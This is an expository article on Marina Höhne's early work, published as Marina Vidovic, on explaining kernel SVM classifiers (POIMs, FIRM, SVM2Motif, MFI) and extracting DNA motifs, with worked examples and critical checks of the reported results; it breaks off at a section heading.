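# Marina Höhne's early work as Marina Vidovic on explaining kernel classifiers and extracting DNA motifs

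## DNA classifiers and the importance scores available before 2015

Marina Höhne, née Vidovic, is a machine-learning researcher who works on explainable AI, the study of what trained models base their outputs on. She heads a department at ATB, a Leibniz institute whose 2022 notice *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy* outlines her career. She studied technomathematics in Aachen and Berlin, and after graduating in 2012 she worked on prosthesis control at Ottobock in Austria. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, her work there included an algorithm that helps prosthesis users adjust after each new fitting. She did her doctorate on explainable AI at TU Berlin between 2014 and 2017, and since November 2022 she has also been a professor at the University of Potsdam.

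Between 2015 and 2017, Marina Höhne published, as Marina Vidovic, methods for finding out what a classifier has learned. The first ones looked for the short sequence patterns that drive the decisions of a DNA classifier that already works well. The methods build on a classifier for DNA sequences and on two importance scores that Sören Sonnenburg, Alexander Zien, Gunnar Rätsch and colleagues developed between 2007 and 2009.

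### Finding splice sites with a support vector machine

In animals and plants, stretches called introns interrupt most genes, and the cell cuts them out of the RNA copy before it makes a protein. *Support Vector Machines and Kernels for Computational Biology* (Ben-Hur, Ong and colleagues, 2008) uses the search for the cutting points, or splice sites, as its running example. Nearly every intron begins with the letters GT (the donor site) and ends with AG (the acceptor site). But GT occurs about 400 million times in human DNA, counting both strands, and *Accurate splice site prediction using support vector machines* (Sonnenburg, Schweikert and colleagues, 2007) puts the share of true sites at roughly 0.1 percent. A classifier therefore has to use a fixed-length window of DNA around each candidate to distinguish true sites from false ones.

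A support vector machine (SVM) does this by computing a score. Training assigns each training sequence xᵢ a coefficient αᵢ, which is zero for the sequences that do not matter. The score of a new sequence x is then

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ κ(xᵢ, x) + b,

where yᵢ is +1 for a true site and −1 for a decoy, b is a constant, and κ is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two sequences are. The sign of s(x) is the decision, and a larger absolute value means a more confident one.

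For DNA the kernel in question is the weighted-degree (WD) kernel, which counts the substrings that two equally long sequences share at the same positions. Write x(j, l) for the substring of x that starts at position j and has length l. In the form that Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues (2015), in *SVM2Motif*, use,

κ(x, x′) = Σₗ Σⱼ 1{x(j, l) = x′(j, l)},

where l runs from 1 to a maximum length K, j runs over all positions at which a substring of that length fits, and 1{…} equals one if the equation inside holds and zero otherwise. Take ACGT and ACTT with K = 3. They share three single letters (at positions 1, 2 and 4), one pair (AC at position 1) and no triple, so the kernel value is 4. The "weighted" in the name comes from earlier versions, which multiply the matches of each length by a factor of their own.

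Researchers wanted to explain this classifier because it was accurate. Sonnenburg, Schweikert and colleagues compared it with Markov chains, simpler models that predict each letter from the few letters before it. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits tasks with very few true cases and reaches 100 percent for a perfect classifier. The SVM scored 52 percent on human acceptor sites and 55 percent on donor sites, while the Markov chain scored 16 and 25 percent. This advantage depended on long windows. On an older set of human donor sites with windows of only 18 letters, the Markov chain scored slightly higher. Much of the information the SVM used was therefore some distance from the splice site, where a biologist would not know in advance what to look for.

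### Why the raw weights mislead

The coefficients αᵢ belong to training sequences, so they reveal nothing directly about patterns. The WD kernel, however, allows a translation. Call a substring of k letters a k-mer, and a k-mer at a given starting position a positional k-mer. Represent each sequence x by a very long list Φ(x) with one entry for every possible positional k-mer up to length K: one if x contains it, zero if not. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the products counts the shared positional k-mers, which is exactly what κ computes. Substituting this into the score and collecting terms gives

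s(x) = Σₗ Σⱼ w(x(j, l), j) + b.

The weight w of a positional k-mer is the sum of αᵢyᵢ over all training sequences that contain it. A kernel SVM of this kind therefore computes a sequence's score as a weighted sum over its positional k-mers, and software can list the weights.

Importance cannot be read reliably off that list, because k-mers overlap and so do not occur independently. A sequence with AC at position 1, for example, necessarily has A at position 1 and C at position 2. Suppose a classifier has b = 0 and only two non-zero weights, 1 for A at position 1 and 2 for AC at position 1. Setting the weight of A to zero and adding 1 to the weights of AA, AC, AG and AT at position 1 leaves every sequence's score unchanged, since an A at position 1 is always followed by one of the four letters. The classifier is the same, but A now ranks below AA, AG and AT, which it previously outranked.

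### Positional oligomer importance matrices

Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues (2008), in *POIMs*, proposed to measure instead how far the presence of a k-mer moves the expected score. For a k-mer y at position j they define

Q(y, j) = E[s(X) | y at position j] − E[s(X)],

where X is a random sequence. Vidovic's papers draw X uniformly, so that each letter has probability 1/4 at each position. The values for all k-mers of one length at all positions form a positional oligomer importance matrix, or POIM ("oligomer" is another word for k-mer). Subtracting the average score supplies a baseline, without which the size of an expected score would be hard to interpret.

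In the two-weight classifier above, a random sequence has A at position 1 with probability 1/4 and starts with AC with probability 1/16, so E[s(X)] = 1/4 · 1 + 1/16 · 2 = 0.375. If position 1 is fixed to A, the sequence always receives the weight 1, and C follows with probability 1/4, so the expected score is 1 + 1/4 · 2 = 1.5.

| Positional k-mer | Own weight | Expected score if present | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
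| A at 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| C at 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| AC at 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.625 |
| AG at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |

C at position 2 has no weight of its own but still has a positive importance, because it makes AC more likely. The importance of AG includes the contribution of the A it contains. The values are also the same for the rewritten list of weights, since Q depends only on the scores.

Computing each expectation directly would require a sum over all 4ᴸ sequences of length L. Zien, Philips and Sonnenburg (2007) showed how to avoid this in *Computing Positional Oligomer Importance Matrices (POIMs)*. A k-mer that is statistically independent of the one under study contributes equally to both expectations, so it cancels when they are subtracted. A k-mer that requires a different nucleotide at a shared position has conditional probability zero. The few remaining terms can share intermediate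 results, so a recursion can produce the whole matrix with an amount of computation that depends on the matrix's size.

In a 2009 simulation, Zien and co-authors planted the string GATTACA near position 35 in 2,500 random sequences, each time replacing one randomly chosen letter of it with a random letter. They then trained an SVM with a position-tolerant variant of the WD kernel to distinguish these from 2,500 sequences without the planted string. Most of the positive examples did not contain the intact string, so the SVM put its weight on shorter pieces of it. GATTACA looked erratic in the raw weights, and strings that differed from it by one or two letters were indistinguishable from noise. The importance scores added up the contributions of the pieces and still ranked the full string first.

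The method also found known patterns in real DNA. Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues trained an SVM on 100,000 candidate acceptor sites of the worm *C. elegans*. Close to the site, the 7-mers with the highest importance were TTTCAGG and TTTCAGA, which match the known acceptor pattern. Around 43 letters upstream, GGTAAGT and its variants scored highly. These are part of the donor pattern at the other end of the worm's typically short introns. This agreement with known biology is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the simulation, where the experimenters knew what the classifier had to find.

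### The background assumption

Under a uniform background, a POIM corrects only for correlation caused by overlap, although descriptions of these scores often state more generally that they take the correlation between features into account. All letters are independent in this case, so two k-mers can depend on each other only by sharing a position. For example, giving the small classifier a third weight, say 5 for G at position 10, does not change the importance of A at position 1, because the new weight adds 5/4 to both expectations.

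Real genomes are not uniformly random. Ben-Hur and colleagues note that exons typically contain more G and C than introns, so a G in one place makes a G elsewhere in the same exon more likely. Sonnenburg, Schweikert and colleagues found a periodic pattern in exon sequence that comes from the reading frame, the grouping of letters into threes. Every candidate acceptor splice site has AG at the same position, while a uniformly random sequence has it there once in 16 cases. A POIM therefore averages the classifier's score mostly over kinds of sequences that would never occur in training or use.

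Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues conceded that their background model, which allows unequal letter frequencies but treats positions as independent, is "quite simplistic", but judged it sufficient for their applications. The 2007 report also covers Markov backgrounds, in which each letter depends on the ones before it. With a uniform background, the importance values depend only on the classifier, and a k-mer cannot gain importance merely because it tends to occur in the genome alongside another k-mer that the classifier uses. This makes the values useful for studying what the classifier responds to, but a poor basis for claims about which patterns matter in actual genes. Later methods that start from POIMs have the same limitation.

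### A generalisation to any feature

POIMs apply only to sequences and to scores that are weighted sums of k-mers. In *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) extended the idea to any real-valued score s and any feature f, meaning any number computed from an input. Their measure, FIRM, first computes the conditional expected score q(t) = E[s(X) | f(X) = t], which is the average score of all inputs whose feature value is t. The importance of f is the standard deviation of q(f(X)), which measures how much this average varies across the feature's values.

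If q is flat, the feature has no effect on the score on average, but it can still affect the score in combination with other features. For example, if the score is the product of two independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, each input has a FIRM of zero, although the two together fully determine the score. Only a feature that depends on both inputs would reveal this.

For k-mers, FIRM is the POIM value multiplied by √(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the k-mer occurs. Under a uniform background, this factor is the same for all k-mers of one length but shrinks as they get longer, so FIRM and POIMs can rank k-mers of different lengths differently. In the small example, the POIM value of AC is more than twice that of A. Their FIRM values are close, at 0.68 for AC and 0.65 for A, because AC changes the score more but occurs in far fewer sequences.

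FIRM's generality makes it hard to compute. It requires the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown, and the average of a possibly very complicated score over all inputs that share a feature value. Estimating that average from data fails when few examples share the value. For example, a particular 10-mer appears at a particular position in about one in a million uniformly random sequences. Zien, Krämer and colleagues give exact solutions for linear scores when the inputs are normally distributed, binary with known covariance, or sequences from a Markov model, and an approximation for non-linear scores on normally distributed inputs. In *ML2Motif*, Vidovic, Kloft and colleagues (2017) consider FIRM computationally infeasible outside such cases. The feature importance measure that Vidovic proposed in 2016 uses sampling instead.

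### From long tables to motifs

For DNA, the more immediate difficulty was the size of the tables. Four letters give 4⁵ = 1,024 different 5-mers, already a lot to inspect at every position, and 4¹⁰, or about a million, different 10-mers. In a window of 141 letters, as in the worm data, a POIM for 10-mers has some 138 million entries. Vidovic and colleagues put the practical limit at about k = 12 for computing POIMs and about k = 5 for reading them by eye, but many biological patterns are longer than that.

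One existing aid was the differential POIM, which condenses the tables to one number per length and position. Let q(l, j) be the largest absolute importance of any k-mer of length l at position j. The differential POIM is

Ω(l, j) = q(l, j) − max{q(l−1, j), q(l−1, j+1)},

the gain from considering strings one letter longer. In the small classifier, Ω at position 1 is 2.625 − 1.125 = 1.5 for length 2 and zero for length 3, since a third letter adds nothing. The peak thus gives the length and the start of the pattern. Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues tested this on random sequences of 50 letters with GATTACA planted at position 10 and AGTAGTG at position 30. The peaks fell at exactly these positions and at length 7, even after random letters had replaced two of the seven in each string. With four or five replacements the peaks moved towards shorter lengths.

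What the differential POIM leaves out is the pattern itself. A workshop version of *SVM2Motif* points out that neither kind of POIM can specify a motif's sequence. A motif is a short pattern that matters for the label and that may vary from one occurrence to the next, so a single k-mer rarely captures it. Biologists usually write it as a position weight matrix (PWM), a table with the probability of each letter at each position of the motif. A PWM for a motif that is usually CAG might look like this:

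| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probability of a string is the product of its entries, so CAG has probability 0.7 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.343 and TAG has probability 0.1 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.049. The table grows by four numbers per letter, so a motif of length 10 needs 40 numbers, where the POIM has a million per position. The PWM is this small because it treats positions as independent, so it cannot represent either-or patterns. If a motif is AA half the time and TT the other half, its PWM has 0.5 for A and 0.5 for T in both columns, and so gives AT and TA, which never occur, the same probability as AA and TT.

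Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues already needed such a summary in 2008. In fruit-fly DNA, a known regulatory pattern ranked 1,024th among the 7-mers, behind many strings rich in C and G, and they reported that they were working on ways to cluster high-scoring k-mers into motifs resembling PWMs. In *Opening the Black Box* (2015), Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate PWM, computing the importance matrix it would produce, and adjusting the PWM until that matrix matched the classifier's own.

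## Recovering DNA motifs from a support vector machine, 2015

Vidovic, Görnitz, Müller, Rätsch and Kloft presented this approach in 2015 in *Opening the Black Box*, at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD, and at greater length in *SVM2Motif*, in the journal PLOS ONE. Both papers use the same method, which takes the POIM of a trained SVM and returns one or more PWMs. Some starting values and most of the experiments differ.

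### From a candidate motif to its importance matrix

A candidate motif consists of a PWM r with k columns, a starting position μ, and a spread σ that expresses uncertainty about the start. Vidovic and colleagues turn these into a weight for every k-mer z at every position i:

v(z, i) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(i − μ)² / (2σ²)) · r(z₁, 1) · r(z₂, 2) · … · r(zₖ, k).

The part before the r's is a bell curve that peaks at μ, and the product of the r's is the probability of z under the PWM. With the PWM for CAG shown earlier, μ = 10 and σ = 1, CAG has the weight 0.399 · 0.343 = 0.137 at position 10 and 0.242 · 0.343 = 0.083 at position 11, while TAG at position 10 has the weight 0.399 · 0.049 = 0.020.

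These weights replace the SVM's own. Adding up the weights of all k-mers in a sequence x gives a score s̄(x). Vidovic and colleagues call the POIM of this score, with entries R(y, j), the motifPOIM. It is the POIM an SVM would have if it had learned only the candidate motif.

As in any POIM with a uniform background, k-mers that do not overlap y cancel, so computing R takes only a short sum. An overlapping k-mer contributes its weight times (4ᶜ − 1)/4ᵏ if it matches y at all c shared positions, and its weight times −1/4ᵏ if it doesn't. For 3-mers, the factor is 63/64 for y itself, 15/64 for a matching overlap of two letters, 3/64 for a matching overlap of one letter, and −1/64 for any mismatch. These factors are the same at every position, so the program computes them once per k-mer. It also skips positions more than 3σ from μ, where the bell curve is almost zero.

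### Fitting the motif to the classifier

The fit looks for the motif whose R is closest to the classifier's POIM, Q. For a single motif the quantity to minimise is

f = ½ Σ_y Σ_j (λ R(y, j) − Q(y, j))²,

where λ is a non-negative weight for the motif as a whole. If there are several motifs, the program adds up their weighted matrices before it subtracts Q. Two PWMs can therefore represent the either-or patterns that a single one cannot, provided that the user asks for two.

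For long motifs the full POIM is too large to compute, so Vidovic and colleagues cut the motif into overlapping pieces of two or three letters. With two-letter pieces, a motif of 20 letters becomes 19 pieces. The first piece consists of columns 1 and 2 of the PWM and starts at μ, the next consists of columns 2 and 3 and starts at μ + 1, and so on. The sum of the pieces' matrices then has to match the SVM's POIM for pairs, which has only 16 entries per position. Neighbouring pieces share a column, which links them into one motif. The drawback is that the fit itself uses only the importance of pairs or triples, so longer k-mers influence the result only through the starting values.

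A standard optimiser, L-BFGS-B, adjusts the PWM, μ, σ and λ to reduce f while keeping each parameter within set bounds. Since f is not convex, it can have many local minima, and the optimiser may stop in a poor one. (A convex variant followed in 2017.) The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and the user supplies much of it by estimating from the differential POIM how many motifs there are, where each begins and how long it is. The starting PWM assigns 0.7 to the leading letter at each position, taken from the highest-scoring POIM entries, and 0.1 to each of the other three. The number of motifs and their lengths stay fixed during the fit.

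Vidovic and colleagues call the extraction automatic in the abstract of *Opening the Black Box*, but only the steps after these choices are automatic. *SVM2Motif* lists the automatic choice of starting values as future work. Vidovic's published code, *poim2motif*, divides the work in the same way. The user runs one task to create the POIM and a second to compute the motif.

### Tests with planted motifs

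To score the results, Vidovic and colleagues used a measure of motif reconstruction quality (MRQ). If t is the reference PWM and r the extracted one, both with k columns,

MRQ = (1/k) Σ_p [1 − ½ Σ_c (t(c, p) − r(c, p))²],

where p runs over the positions and c over the four letters. Identical tables score 1. A position scores 0 if the reference is certain of one letter and the extracted table is certain of another.

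The basic test used 10,000 random sequences of 30 letters. A quarter of them contained CCTATA at a fixed position and formed the positive class. An SVM separated the classes with 99.87 percent accuracy. The extracted PWM had CCTATA as its most likely sequence, and its MRQ was 0.93.

That score is weak evidence that the fit works, because the starting table could have reached it alone. A column with 0.7 on the right letter and 0.1 on the others scores 1 − ½(0.3² + 3 · 0.1²) = 0.94, a calculation that neither paper contains. If the differential POIM and the POIM supply the right six letters, the optimiser cannot improve the letters, and in this case it slightly lowered the score. Runs from random starting tables are better evidence. Over 30 such runs the average MRQ was 0.80, compared with about 0.55 when the SVM had learned nothing, so the fit moves a PWM towards the planted motif. From a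 random start, the fit needed 39 iterations on average, compared with 14 from the informed start. Vidovic and colleagues conclude that the informed start is more stable and reliable than a random one, and their results support this.

For a longer planted motif, GATACATTAGGC, the SVM was perfectly accurate and all twelve letters came out as the most likely ones, but the MRQ was only 0.65, while a table with 0.25 in every cell would have scored 0.625. Vidovic and colleagues therefore added a second score based only on the most likely letter at each position, and the motif scored 1 on it. In a third data set, with both motifs planted in the same sequences, the two PWMs had MRQs of 0.85 and 0.84, again with every letter right. The extracted letters thus seem more trustworthy than their probabilities.

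*SVM2Motif* also covers overlapping motifs, meaning alternative patterns that occupy some of the same positions. One eighth of the sequences contained AATCTGGCGGT from position 5, and another eighth contained CAATAGCCTGATGGC from position 10. No sequence could contain both, because the two strings have different letters at all six positions they share. The user could read both starting points off the differential POIM, and the fit recovered both motifs in about 23 seconds. This was easier because the strings differed at every shared position. If two motifs have the same letter at a shared position, the importance of pairs alone does not show which beginning belongs to which ending, and the fit depends on the lengths the user set.

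The longest planted motif had 200 letters, TCGGA repeated 40 times, in sequences of 400 letters. Vidovic and colleagues divided the POIM into ten parts and searched each for a motif of 20 letters. The ten PWMs, when joined, reproduced the planted motif adequately. This supports the claim that the method can handle motifs of hundreds of letters, although dividing the POIM requires a good idea of where the motif begins and ends.

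### The mutation test

Real motifs vary, so Vidovic and colleagues repeated the CCTATA test with mutated letters. In the words of the workshop version, Vidovic and colleagues flipped any of the six letters, "each with probability p". The results in *SVM2Motif* include the following:

| Mutation probability p | SVM accuracy | MRQ, informed start | MRQ, random starts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
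| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.994 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.616 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

They attribute the collapse at 70 percent to the SVM, which no longer separates the classes. This is reasonable, because a method that explains a classifier cannot extract a motif the classifier has not learned.

The reported accuracy of 99.4 percent at 60 percent mutation is harder to accept. The following check is not in the papers. If each letter changes to a different one with probability 0.6, it survives with probability 0.4, while a random sequence has the same letter there with probability 0.25. A classifier can use only the number of positions that match CCTATA. The best rule for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, calls a sequence positive if at least two positions match. It is right for 77 percent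 of the positive sequences and 53 percent of the negative ones, which gives a limit of 65 percent. If a mutated letter may by chance be redrawn as the old one, the limit rises to 79 percent.

The description and the table are therefore inconsistent, unless Vidovic and colleagues measured accuracy on the training sequences, which an SVM can partly memorise, or "mutation" means something else. For instance, if at most one letter per sequence changed, accuracy above 99 percent would be possible, but it should then have stayed that high at mutation levels of 70 percent and above. The workshop version also gives a different outcome, reporting the correct motif only up to a mutation level of 50 percent. Until someone reruns the experiment, the MRQ of 0.92 at 60 percent is weak evidence that the method tolerates heavy mutation.

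### Handwritten digits

The method is not limited to DNA, and in *Opening the Black Box* Vidovic and colleagues also applied it to USPS, a collection of 9,298 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They turned each image into a string of 256 zeros and ones by reducing each pixel to black or white and reading the pixels along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that visits every pixel and tends to keep neighbours close together in the sequence. A WD kernel with substrings of up to eight pixels classified the digits better than a linear kernel on the grey values, so the longer substrings carried useful information.

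They then trained SVMs on two pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart, 3 against 8 and 2 against 9. The motif covered the whole sequence, so they did not have to estimate its start or length. For 3 against 8, the highest-scoring positions lay on the strokes that an 8 has and a 3 lacks. Those are the right positions, but the evidence is purely visual. Subtracting the average 3 from the average 8 would probably highlight the same strokes without an SVM, and the paper does not include this comparison.

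### Human splice sites and MEME

The main test on real data used human acceptor splice sites. Vidovic and colleagues used the splice-site motif from JASPAR as the reference. JASPAR is an open database of DNA motifs, and its small splice-site collection summarises sites in the human genome. They compared their method with MEME, a widely used program that searches a set of sequences for recurring patterns.

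In the differential POIM, importance rose sharply at position 45 and the last high entries ended at position 63, so Vidovic and colleagues set the motif length to 19. True sites and decoys both have AG at positions 60 and 61, so the SVM cannot use it to separate the classes. The team entered both letters in the final PWM by hand with probability 1.

They scored the results with the MRQ, multiplied by 100:

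| Positive sequences | MEME, 21 letters | SVM2Motif, 19 letters | MEME, 20 letters | SVM2Motif, 20 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 94.77 | 98.92 | 90.20 | 98.60 |
| 700 | 90.06 | 98.51 | 88.78 | 98.31 |
| 2,000 | 89.95 | 98.67 | 90.40 | 97.66 |

SVM2Motif scored higher in every comparison, and the fit took 4 to 23 seconds. Vidovic and colleagues conclude that the method is more robust than MEME.

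The two programs had different tasks, however. MEME received only the positive sequences, while the SVM also received an equal number of decoys. MEME also had to locate the motif itself, whereas for SVM2Motif a person had read the position off the differential POIM. MEME's 21-letter motif began two positions before the reference with 400 sequences and four positions before it with 700 and 2,000. Vidovic and colleagues attribute MEME's lower score with 400 sequences to this misplacement.

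The inserted letters also raise the score. According to *HMMSplicer*, a paper on a tool for finding splice junctions, 98.3 percent of human introns run from GT to AG and another 1.5 percent from GC to AG. A and G are therefore almost certain at these two positions in the reference. A flat column scores 0.625 at a position whose letter is certain, so inserting the right letter there adds 0.375. In a motif of 20 letters, two such insertions add 3.75 points. With flat columns instead, the 98.60 for 400 sequences would be about 94.85, which is still well above MEME's 90.20 at the same length but about the same as the 94.77 that MEME reached with 21 letters.

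The test doesn't include a simpler method for comparison, such as counting how often each letter occurs at each position of the true sites. This is possible because all windows are aligned on the splice site. With 400 sites, sampling error would lower the resulting table's score by less than 0.1 points on average, so the table should score about 99.9 if the sites come from the same population as the JASPAR motif. A high score in this test therefore doesn't prove that an SVM was needed to find the motif, although counting reveals nothing about the SVM itself.

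### How much the quality score can show

Even an uninformative result can score high on this 100-point scale. In *Opening the Black Box*, Vidovic and colleagues put the average score of a completely random sequence at 89.31. Under the published formula, however, random sequences with one definite letter per position cannot average more than 62.5, whatever the reference, so 89.31 more likely belongs to a flat table or something close to it. If 89.31 is the floor, only about 11 points separate an uninformative result from a perfect one. SVM2Motif's 98.92 then covers about 90 percent of that distance and MEME's 94.77 about half. With 2,000 sequences, MEME scores barely above the floor, although it had found a recognisable splice-site motif a few positions away.

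Within this narrow range, the scores can rank motifs differently from a visual comparison. Vidovic and colleagues ran the splice-site fit with three fixed values of σ. The motif for σ = 0.01 scored 90.1 and the one for σ = 0.1 scored 97.58, yet they found the first much more similar to the true motif. The best fit, with the smallest value of f, came with σ = 1, which scored 97.03, slightly below the motif for σ = 0.1.

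The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference has T with probability 0.5, C with 0.3, and A and G with 0.1 each. A table that gives T a probability of 1 has the right letter but scores 0.82, while a flat table that gives every letter the same probability scores 0.945. Much of an acceptor motif is mixed like this, so a blurred PWM can score higher than a sharp one with the right letters. Habib, Kaplan and colleagues (2008), in *A Novel Bayesian DNA Motif Comparison Method for Clustering and Retrieval*, had already described a related weakness of scores based on Euclidean distance, such as the MRQ. These scores give agreement at an uninformative position the same weight as agreement at a position with a strong preference. Their own score, which also rewards distance from the background, was better at recognising motifs of the same DNA-binding protein.

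Another remedy is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a match as good. Tomtom, a program available since 2007, tries every alignment of two motifs, keeps the best score and converts it into a P-value that accounts for their length and information content. In *Tomtom-lite*, Schreiber (2025) made this calculation up to about a thousand times faster and used it to label the patterns that drive a neural network's outputs. Such a test would have allowed for the shift in MEME's motif and given the 2015 scores a proper baseline.

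Even a perfect comparison with JASPAR would measure agreement with biology, but the method is meant to describe a classifier. An SVM may separate splice sites from decoys using features that are missing from JASPAR, and a faithful description of that SVM would then score lower. The natural measure of faithfulness is how much of the SVM's POIM the fitted motif fails to reproduce. Vidovic and colleagues report the remaining squared error for the splice-site runs, between 175 and 288, but not the total squared size of the POIMs, so it is unclear whether the motif accounts for most of what the SVM learned or only the most visible part.

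## A feature importance measure for any classifier, 2016, and the testing of explanations

SVM2Motif works only with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum over positional k-mers. A neural network, or an SVM with a different kernel, generally has no such weights. In *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms* (2016), Vidovic, Müller and colleagues therefore proposed the Measure of Feature Importance (MFI), which only requires running the classifier on many inputs and recording its scores. They write that MFI applies to any learning machine, explains both whole models and single decisions, and can detect features that matter only through their interaction with others. The first claim follows directly from the definition, but the other two need qualification.

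### One formula for models and single inputs

The definition is

S(t) = E[s(X) φ(X) | f(X) = t],

where X is a random input, s is the classifier's score, f is a feature and t is one of its values. The new element compared with FIRM is φ, which Vidovic and colleagues call the explanation mode. It determines the form of the explanation.

To explain the decision on a single input z, the user sets φ to 1, which leaves E[s(X) | f(X) = t]. For an image, f returns the grey value of one pixel, and t is that pixel's value in z. For a DNA sequence, f returns the k letters starting at a given position, and t is the k-mer at that position in z. The result is the average score of random inputs that share this feature with z. For DNA with a uniform background, it equals the POIM value plus a constant, the overall average score.

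Such an explanation uses only one detail of z at a time. In the small classifier from the first section, A at position 1 had weight 1 and AC at position 1 had weight 2. The A therefore gets the same value, 1.5, in ACGT and in AGGT. Replacing it would lower the score by 3 in ACGT, where it also completes AC, but by only 1 in AGGT. Instance-based MFI thus selects the entries of a general table that apply to z, and these can differ considerably from what a letter or pixel contributes in the context of z.

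To explain the model as a whole, the user drops the condition f(X) = t and uses φ to represent the features. For images, φ(X) is the image itself, so S contains, for each pixel, the average product of its value and the score. For DNA, φ(X) is a list of zeros and ones recording which positional k-mers the sequence contains. The entry in S for a k-mer with probability p is p times the expected score of the sequences that contain it.

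Vidovic and colleagues describe POIMs and FIRM as special cases of MFI. This is true of POIMs up to constants and scaling, but FIRM also requires computing a standard deviation. The scaling can change how k-mers of different lengths rank against each other. If the average score is subtracted first, the model-based MFI value of a k-mer is p times its POIM value. In the small classifier, this gives 0.28 for A at position 1 and 0.16 for AC, whereas POIM and FIRM both rank AC first. All three measures rank k-mers of the same length in the same order.

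### Estimation by sampling

An exact average over all inputs is rarely possible, so Vidovic and colleagues draw a sample, keep the inputs with f(x) = t and average over those. This works well only for short k-mers. Of 1,000 random sequences, about 62 have a particular 2-mer at a given position, about 16 have a particular 3-mer and about one has a particular 5-mer. For the 3-mer, the typical error of an average over 16 sequences is a quarter of the score's standard deviation. For the 5-mer, the chance that the sample contains no matching sequence is about 38 percent.

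A simple remedy, which the paper does not mention, is to draw random sequences and write the k-mer into each of them, so that all 1,000 count. This works if the letters are independent, but it requires a new batch for every k-mer. Explaining one sequence of 30 letters through its 3-mers would take 28 batches, or 28,000 runs of the classifier, which is feasible for an SVM.

The printed estimator has a more basic problem. It takes the average of s(x)φ(x) over the inputs with f(x) = t and subtracts the product of the means of s and φ over the same inputs. When φ is 1, both terms equal the mean of s, so the estimate is zero for every pixel and every k-mer, whatever the classifier. To explain single decisions, one has to follow the definition and leave out the subtraction, as Vidovic and colleagues presumably did for their own examples.

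The subtraction helps in model-based use. Without it, a pixel with the value 1 in every image would receive the average score as its importance, although a constant pixel cannot explain any difference between images. With the subtraction, however, the estimator approaches a covariance as the sample grows, and not the quantity in the definition, as the paper states.

The result also depends on where the sample comes from, which the paper does not specify for images. Random noise has the same drawback as uniformly random DNA, since it looks nothing like real inputs. Real digits avoid this but bring back correlations between pixels. Suppose a classifier's score is the value of pixel A, both A and its neighbour B are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and B equals A in 90 percent of the images. MFI is then 1 for A and 0.8 for B, even though the classifier ignores B.

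### The kernel version

Plain MFI multiplies the score by φ, so in model-based use it captures only linear relations between the two. Kernel MFI replaces the product with comparisons between pairs of inputs:

S⁺(t) = Cov[κ₁(s(X), s(·)), κ₂(φ(X), φ(·)) | f(X) = t].

Here κ₁ measures how similar two scores are, and κ₂ measures how similar two values of φ are. If φ matters to the classifier, inputs with similar values of φ should tend to have similar scores.

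Vidovic and colleagues connect this to the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between two quantities that Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. HSIC is the squared size of the covariance above. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the two quantities are independent. To estimate it from n inputs, one fills an n-by-n table K with the similarities of the scores and a second table L with those of φ. The paper gives the estimate as the trace of KL, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is larger when large entries coincide. Apart from a scaling factor, this is correct only after one removes the row and column averages from the tables. Otherwise even independent quantities would get a positive value, because all entries of a Gaussian kernel are positive.

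A score of s(x) = x² illustrates the difference between the two versions. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. With φ(x) = x, plain MFI is the average of x³, which is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. For the kernel version, let κ₁ and κ₂ be 1 if the two values they compare are equal and 0 otherwise, and draw two inputs at random. The inputs are equal with probability 1/3, and their scores are equal with probability 5/9. If input and score were independent, both would match with probability 5/27. But equal inputs always have equal scores, so both match with probability 9/27. HSIC in this case is the difference, 4/27, which is above zero, so the kernel version detects the feature.

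The advantage is real but has little to do with interaction, since x² depends on a single feature. FIRM would also detect this dependence, because the average score at x = t is t², which varies with t.

The kernel version compares every input with every other, so its running time rises quickly with sample size. Vidovic and colleagues measured the increase and describe it as almost exponential. From about 215 samples on, consecutive results hardly differed. The team considered anything between 500 and 2,000 samples a good compromise and used 1,000. The stability of the results is only weak evidence that they are accurate. If each run extends the previous sample, one more input can barely change an average over 215, even if that average is still some way from the true value. *ML2Motif* later provided a better check by comparing sampled values with exact POIMs.

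### Features that matter only together

The claim about interactions needs a different test. The exclusive-or of two fair bits is a score that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. As in the product example used for FIRM, each bit alone is independent of the score, although the two together determine it. Kernel MFI for a single bit is therefore zero for any choice of kernels.

The result changes if φ contains both bits. Two random inputs have the same pair with probability 1/4 and the same score with probability 1/2, so both would match with probability 1/8 if pair and score were unrelated. Both actually match with probability 1/4, which gives an HSIC of 1/8. But plain MFI also detects the interaction if φ is 1 for the pair (0, 1) and 0 otherwise, since the covariance of φ with the score is then 1/8 as well. Detecting the interaction therefore depends on the choice of φ and does not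 require the kernel.

MFI can therefore find features that matter only in combination, but only if the user suspects which ones belong together or tries all combinations. For DNA, the k-mers in φ cover interactions between neighbouring letters but not distant ones. An image of 256 pixels has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples to try. Using the whole image as φ would show that some interaction exists, but not where. The paper contains no experiment with such a feature, so only the definition supports the claim.

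### Blurring the most relevant pixels

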